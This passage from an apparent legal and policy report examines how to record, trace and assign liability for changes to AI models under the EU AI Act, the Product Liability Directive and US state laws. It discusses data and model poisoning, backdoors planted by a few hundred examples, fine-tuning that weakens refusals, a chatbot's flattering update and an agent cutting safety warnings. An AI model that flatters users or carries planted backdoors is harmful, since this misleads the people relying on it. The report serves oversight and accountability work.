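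Outsiders without the developer's help have even less evidence. Someone who suspects that a company trained on a certain text might check whether the model predicts it unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this isn't proof. Measuring how often the test gives a false alarm would require copies of the model trained without the text, which only the developer could make. They consider three methods sound: planting specially made random text in advance, watermarking the data, and getting the model to reproduce long passages. Nobody reported doing the last of these in the DeepSeek R1 case.

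### What the public can see

Customers of a closed model usually see only what the company publishes about it. The table compares common public records with what an investigator inside the company needs.

| Public record | What it tells an outsider | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | When the company reports having changed the weights | Hashes of the weights on every server, with times |
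| Published system prompt | The text the company chose to publish | The exact text sent with each request, and who edited it |
| Release notes | Changes the company thought worth announcing | All changes, including faults, experiments and emergency fixes |
| System card, a report published with a new model | A summary of tests on one version | Full results by subject, objections and the approver's name |

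Claude's version names stayed the same during the serving faults of August 2025, Grok's published prompts left out text that the bot was receiving, and OpenAI didn't announce the update that made ChatGPT flatter people. All of this could have happened without any company lying in its public records, because a version name doesn't cover the serving software, and a company won't announce a change it considers minor or doesn't know about.

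An outsider can build a separate record by asking a model the same questions every day and saving the answers. A pharmacist who did this would have seen the warnings disappear in the second week of March. The saved answers wouldn't show whether the weights or the prompt had changed, but they would give a date that the company couldn't alter. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also hash the weights file and examine the model's internals. With a fully open model like Olmo 3, they can search the training data too.

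A closed developer could, with little effort, make its private change log easier to verify by publishing the log's latest hash every day. Outsiders couldn't work out the entries from the hash. If a court or regulator later obtained the log, it could use the published hashes to check whether the company had altered earlier entries. The hashes wouldn't show whether the entries were true or complete, so the regulator would still need to compare the log with server records and interview staff.

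### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

How long to keep a record depends partly on its size. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store a snapshot of the model at every training step, along with the data and settings used, but expect this to cause major storage problems. Even for a model as small as Open-1B, the weights from every step would fill about 270 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would take under 3 terabytes, and a hash for every step would take less than 3 megabytes. A developer can therefore keep all the hashes and approvals indefinitely, and the datasets and selected checkpoints for as long as anyone uses the model or a successor trained on its output. If the developer discards the data too early, it will have hashes of files that no longer exist. The Legal 500 article on compromised models warns that a poisoned model leaves no clean log entry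 showing the tampering, so investigators may need the old files.

Some of the most useful records are also the most private. To trace the bad advice, the pharmacy company needs to know its writers' identities and read its customers' conversations, which include details of the customers' health. Privacy rules restricted which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read when they investigated Claude's faults in 2025. A company can delete conversations after a short time by default but keep those connected with a complaint. It can also store the hash of the prompt and weights with each answer, which helps an investigator without revealing anything about the customer.

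Personal details don't belong in a log that nobody can delete from. If a writer has the right to have their name removed, the company has to break the chain of hashes to remove it. Replacing the name with its hash doesn't help much, because anyone with a list of the writers could hash every name and look for a match. It is better to log a random number for each writer and keep the list that links numbers to names elsewhere. Deleting a line from that list removes the name and leaves the chain intact, but an investigator can then no longer identify the writer.

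Trade secrets limit what outsiders can check. The Legal 500 article notes that model weights may qualify as trade secrets, and developers also guard their data and filters. Choi and colleagues' tests require the developer to show a verifier its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer hand over only hashes at first, then supply the matching files on a disconnected computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer should also restrict internal access to the full change log and record who opens it, because an attacker who read the log would learn which filters the developer uses and which subjects its tests barely cover.

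## Who answers in law when a model is changed?

Safety laws require companies to protect their models, keep records and report serious incidents, and let regulators fine companies that don't. Liability law determines who compensates the people a model has harmed. The European Union has detailed rules of both kinds, but most of the rules on tampering don't apply yet.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

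The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026. The act places most duties on the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. In the pharmacy example, the company that fine-tuned the chatbot is the provider, the pharmacy chain is the deployer, and the contractor that wrote the training examples is neither.

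The strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the act lists uses such as recruitment, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. A general chatbot isn't on either list, so these duties wouldn't have covered Grok's posts about South Africa or ChatGPT's flattery. They probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy chatbot either, unless its provider intended it for a medical purpose that made it a medical device.

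*Article 15* of the act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

The words "where appropriate" are imprecise, and the article doesn't specify how many poisoned documents a system must withstand or which tests a provider must run. On the most natural reading, a provider breaches the duty by lacking suitable measures, so a successful attack doesn't by itself prove a breach. It is also unclear whether the duty covers insiders. An employee with permission to edit a dataset would not normally count as an unauthorised third party, but the sentence on poisoning refers to attacks without limiting who carries them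 out. An honest mistake isn't an attack, and comes under the act's separate duties on accuracy and data quality.

A high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amendment repeats it. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers should consider data poisoning when they assess a system's risks, but most of the law's requirements are those for ordinary software.

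### Logs, documents and incident reports

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Under Article 18, providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation describes where the training data came from and what the provider has changed since.

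These articles don't require some details that belong in a good change record, such as linked hashes or the name of whoever approved a dataset edit. Six months may also be too short. Suppose a recruitment tool starts rejecting one university's graduates in March and nobody notices until November. If six months was a reasonable period for that tool, the provider could lawfully have deleted the March logs.

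Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The article doesn't require providers to report a backdoor found before it has harmed anyone.

### When a modification creates a new provider

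A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. According to *Article 25* in the European Commission's online edition, this happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification to it
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But it doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the new provider responsible for a model it can't examine properly.

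Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply models, tools, services or components for it. Legislators added breaches of these cooperation duties to the offences punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A firm that sells training examples arguably supplies a service or component, but the article doesn't mention data.

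The act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will continue to use it.

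CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. In the main example, the retailer also uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be substantial, and the retailer would become the provider. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, received support or input for the project from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

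Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the latest 12 months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer for any of these, because each depends on what the vendor wrote in its initial assessment. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on such changes.

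Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and documented, much as the FDA does for medical devices. However, the exemption refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release, so it may not cover a recruitment model that learns only when the vendor retrains and replaces it each quarter. The general definition of substantial modification helps the vendor more, because it excludes planned changes to any kind of system. If poisoned examples enter a planned retraining, a regulator could reasonably treat the resulting backdoor as an unplanned change, because the provider foresaw only the retraining.

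Separate assessments can also miss the combined effect of several systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first system's vendor recalibrates the score under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, because its maker tested it on the old scores. That would make patients less safe even though nobody had made a substantial modification.

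### What applies now and what legislators postponed

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The postponement covers the duties on poisoning, logs and documentation, as well as the rules on who becomes a provider. The articles on incident reports and new assessments, which are in other parts of the act, were not postponed, but they have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

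Systems on the market before those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new data is a significant change in design. A vendor that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to argue that it isn't, or to delay a useful update. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

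General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had their own rules since 2 August 2025. Their providers must keep documentation on training and testing up to date and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay. This class normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. These duties are the closest the act currently comes to requiring large developers to guard against tampering, although the article that sets them out doesn't mention poisoned data.

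The 2026 amendment also made the Commission's AI Office the regulator for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for those that form part of a very large online platform. The office can inspect a company's premises, ask staff for explanations and order the company to preserve data and documents. In a case like Grok's, it could therefore demand the internal records that xAI did not publish.

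### The compute test for modified models

Thousands of companies fine-tune general-purpose models, and the European Commission doesn't want to treat each of them as the provider of a new model. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the guidelines assume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

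Olmo 3's larger model has 32 billion weights, and the Allen Institute pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The pharmacy company's 20,000 examples contain about 6 million tokens. Training this model on them once would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the company would need about 300,000 times as much data to reach the threshold.

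If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For Olmo 3, this substitute threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the real one. A company that can't find out how much compute was used to train its model may therefore face a stricter test.

The threshold is a poor measure of changes in behaviour. A few hundred examples can plant a backdoor, and fine-tuning on harmless data with a tiny share of the original computing power can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. However, a company can work out before training begins whether it will cross the threshold. A test based on behaviour would be closer to the real risk, but the company would have to know which behaviours to test, and would miss any backdoor whose trigger it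 didn't know.

The test makes more sense for deciding who should write a model's documentation. A modifier that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that the modifier takes on the full duties if the model has systemic risk. That much paperwork would be excessive for most fine-tuning. The separate rule on intended purpose protects better against harmful fine-tuning. Under that rule, a company that adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing it used.

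Staying below a third may not always be safe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes it as an "indicative criterion", which would leave the Commission free to look at other evidence. Either way, the guidelines don't bind the courts. Orrick also notes that the test applies only to downstream companies. If the original developer retrains its own model, the result is a later stage of the same model, so OpenAI's flattering update would not have counted as a new one.

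### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) gives injured people a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a business's lost profits.

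Software counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, unless somebody develops or supplies it free and open-source outside a commercial activity. Several other provisions bear directly on changed models:

- A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product's release. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
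- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, is liable as a manufacturer. It can escape by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change.
- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party helped to cause the harm. If a poisoner exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

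Claimants must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which would be very hard for a pharmacy customer who can't see the training data. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the recitals give missing logging equipment as an example. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need good records to do so.

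A company that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum the AI Act requires, may lose evidence that would clear it in a later claim under these rules. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer's liability normally lasts ten years from the product's release. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

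The directive lets the manufacturer of a poisoned model argue that nobody could have found the backdoor with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states can restrict this defence. It would be stronger for a hidden preference that evades every known filter than for a fixed phrase that Microsoft's scanner could have recovered.

The pharmacy company could argue that the new directive doesn't cover its chatbot's bad advice, because the directive excludes pure information. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, when it ruled in a case against the Austrian publisher Krone that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed dangerous health advice. The customers would reply that the software itself was faulty, because fine-tuning had changed how it worked. They seem to have the better argument, since a newspaper doesn't generate new advice for each reader,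 but no court has yet applied the directive to this question.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The victim would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### California and New York

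California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders, and how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Any developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. Each developer sets its own criteria for a substantial modification, so outsiders can check only whether it follows them.

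A developer must report unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights if it results in death or injury. The May 2025 change to Grok would not meet this definition because it edited the system prompt, which doesn't alter the weights. Training on poisoned data does alter the weights, but the developer authorised the training run, so it is arguable whether the change counts as unauthorised. The law doesn't require an independent audit, but the developer's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

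New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. The table compares the deadlines.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
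| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

California's AB 316, also in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant in a lawsuit from arguing that an AI system it developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. The pharmacy company therefore couldn't blame the agent that cut the warnings. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was partly at fault. The contractor's omissions would matter to these arguments.

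### Negligence and contract

Where no special law applies, a victim can usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. American courts sometimes decide what was reasonable by comparing *B*, the cost of a precaution, with *P*, the probability of harm without it, multiplied by *L*, the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

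*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose testing the pharmacy chatbot on combined medicines would have cost $5,000, and the update had a 2% chance of causing $2 million in harm. The expected loss was $40,000, so the company should have run the test. If a backdoor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the same harm, the expected loss is $200, and negligence law doesn't require a $5,000 scan for that backdoor alone. Victims of rare attacks may therefore get nothing in negligence, whereas product liability doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer was careful. Nobody has reliable figures for the probability of poisoning, so lawyers on each side could defend very different values of *P*.

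The deployer is often the easiest party to sue because it dealt with the victim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible when its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A deployer that compensates a customer can then try to recover the money from the developer, and the developer from its data supplier.

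Those later claims usually depend on contracts. American courts often refuse to let one business sue another in negligence for purely financial losses, so the pharmacy company might recover nothing from a subcontractor it had no contract with. A limit on the contractor's liability applies even if a court blames the contractor for half of the loss. But it binds only the businesses that agreed to it, so it doesn't reduce what an injured customer can claim.

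### Three test cases

**A poisoned public dataset.** A vendor trains a recruitment tool on a free public dataset to which a stranger has added poisoned documents. The text of the AI Act clearly requires the vendor to have suitable measures against poisoning from December 2027, but it is untested whether ordinary filters are suitable. The dataset's maintainers probably don't need a written agreement with the vendor, because the act exempts tools and components shared under an open licence, though it is debatable whether a dataset is one of these. If poisoned software physically injures someone, the text of the Product Liability Directive is clear that the stranger's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The supplier of a commercial dataset would also be liable if the dataset counts as a component, but this is untested.

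A retailer fine-tunes a general-purpose model on 20,000 examples to rank job applicants. The fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold in the Commission's guidelines, so the retailer is unlikely to become the provider of a new general-purpose model, though this is arguable if the threshold is only indicative. Article 25 clearly makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system once the postponed rules apply. CERRE considers the position less clear if staff only use a general assistant to summarise and compare applications. Product liability is also arguable, because if the retailer fine-tunes the model through the developer's own service, the developer may have consented to the modification, and a court could then treat the change as within the developer's control.

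If a vendor replaces the language model inside its recruitment tool without telling customers, it is arguable whether the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment. The answer depends on what the vendor planned and how much the system's behaviour changed. If an update to a product causes an injury, the manufacturer can't escape liability under the EU's product liability directive by showing that the original version was safe. Consumers also have rights under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, which already applies. A trader must tell them about any change beyond what is needed to keep the product as promised, and they can usually cancel within 30 days if the change makes the product noticeably worse. It is untested whether a more flattering or less careful chatbot counts as worse.

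No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these situations, and none could yet have done so under the AI Act's high-risk rules or the new Product Liability Directive, which do not yet apply. The closest American decision concerns a chatbot's original design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Under that reasoning, someone harmed by a changed model would have to persuade a court that the change was part of the model's design.
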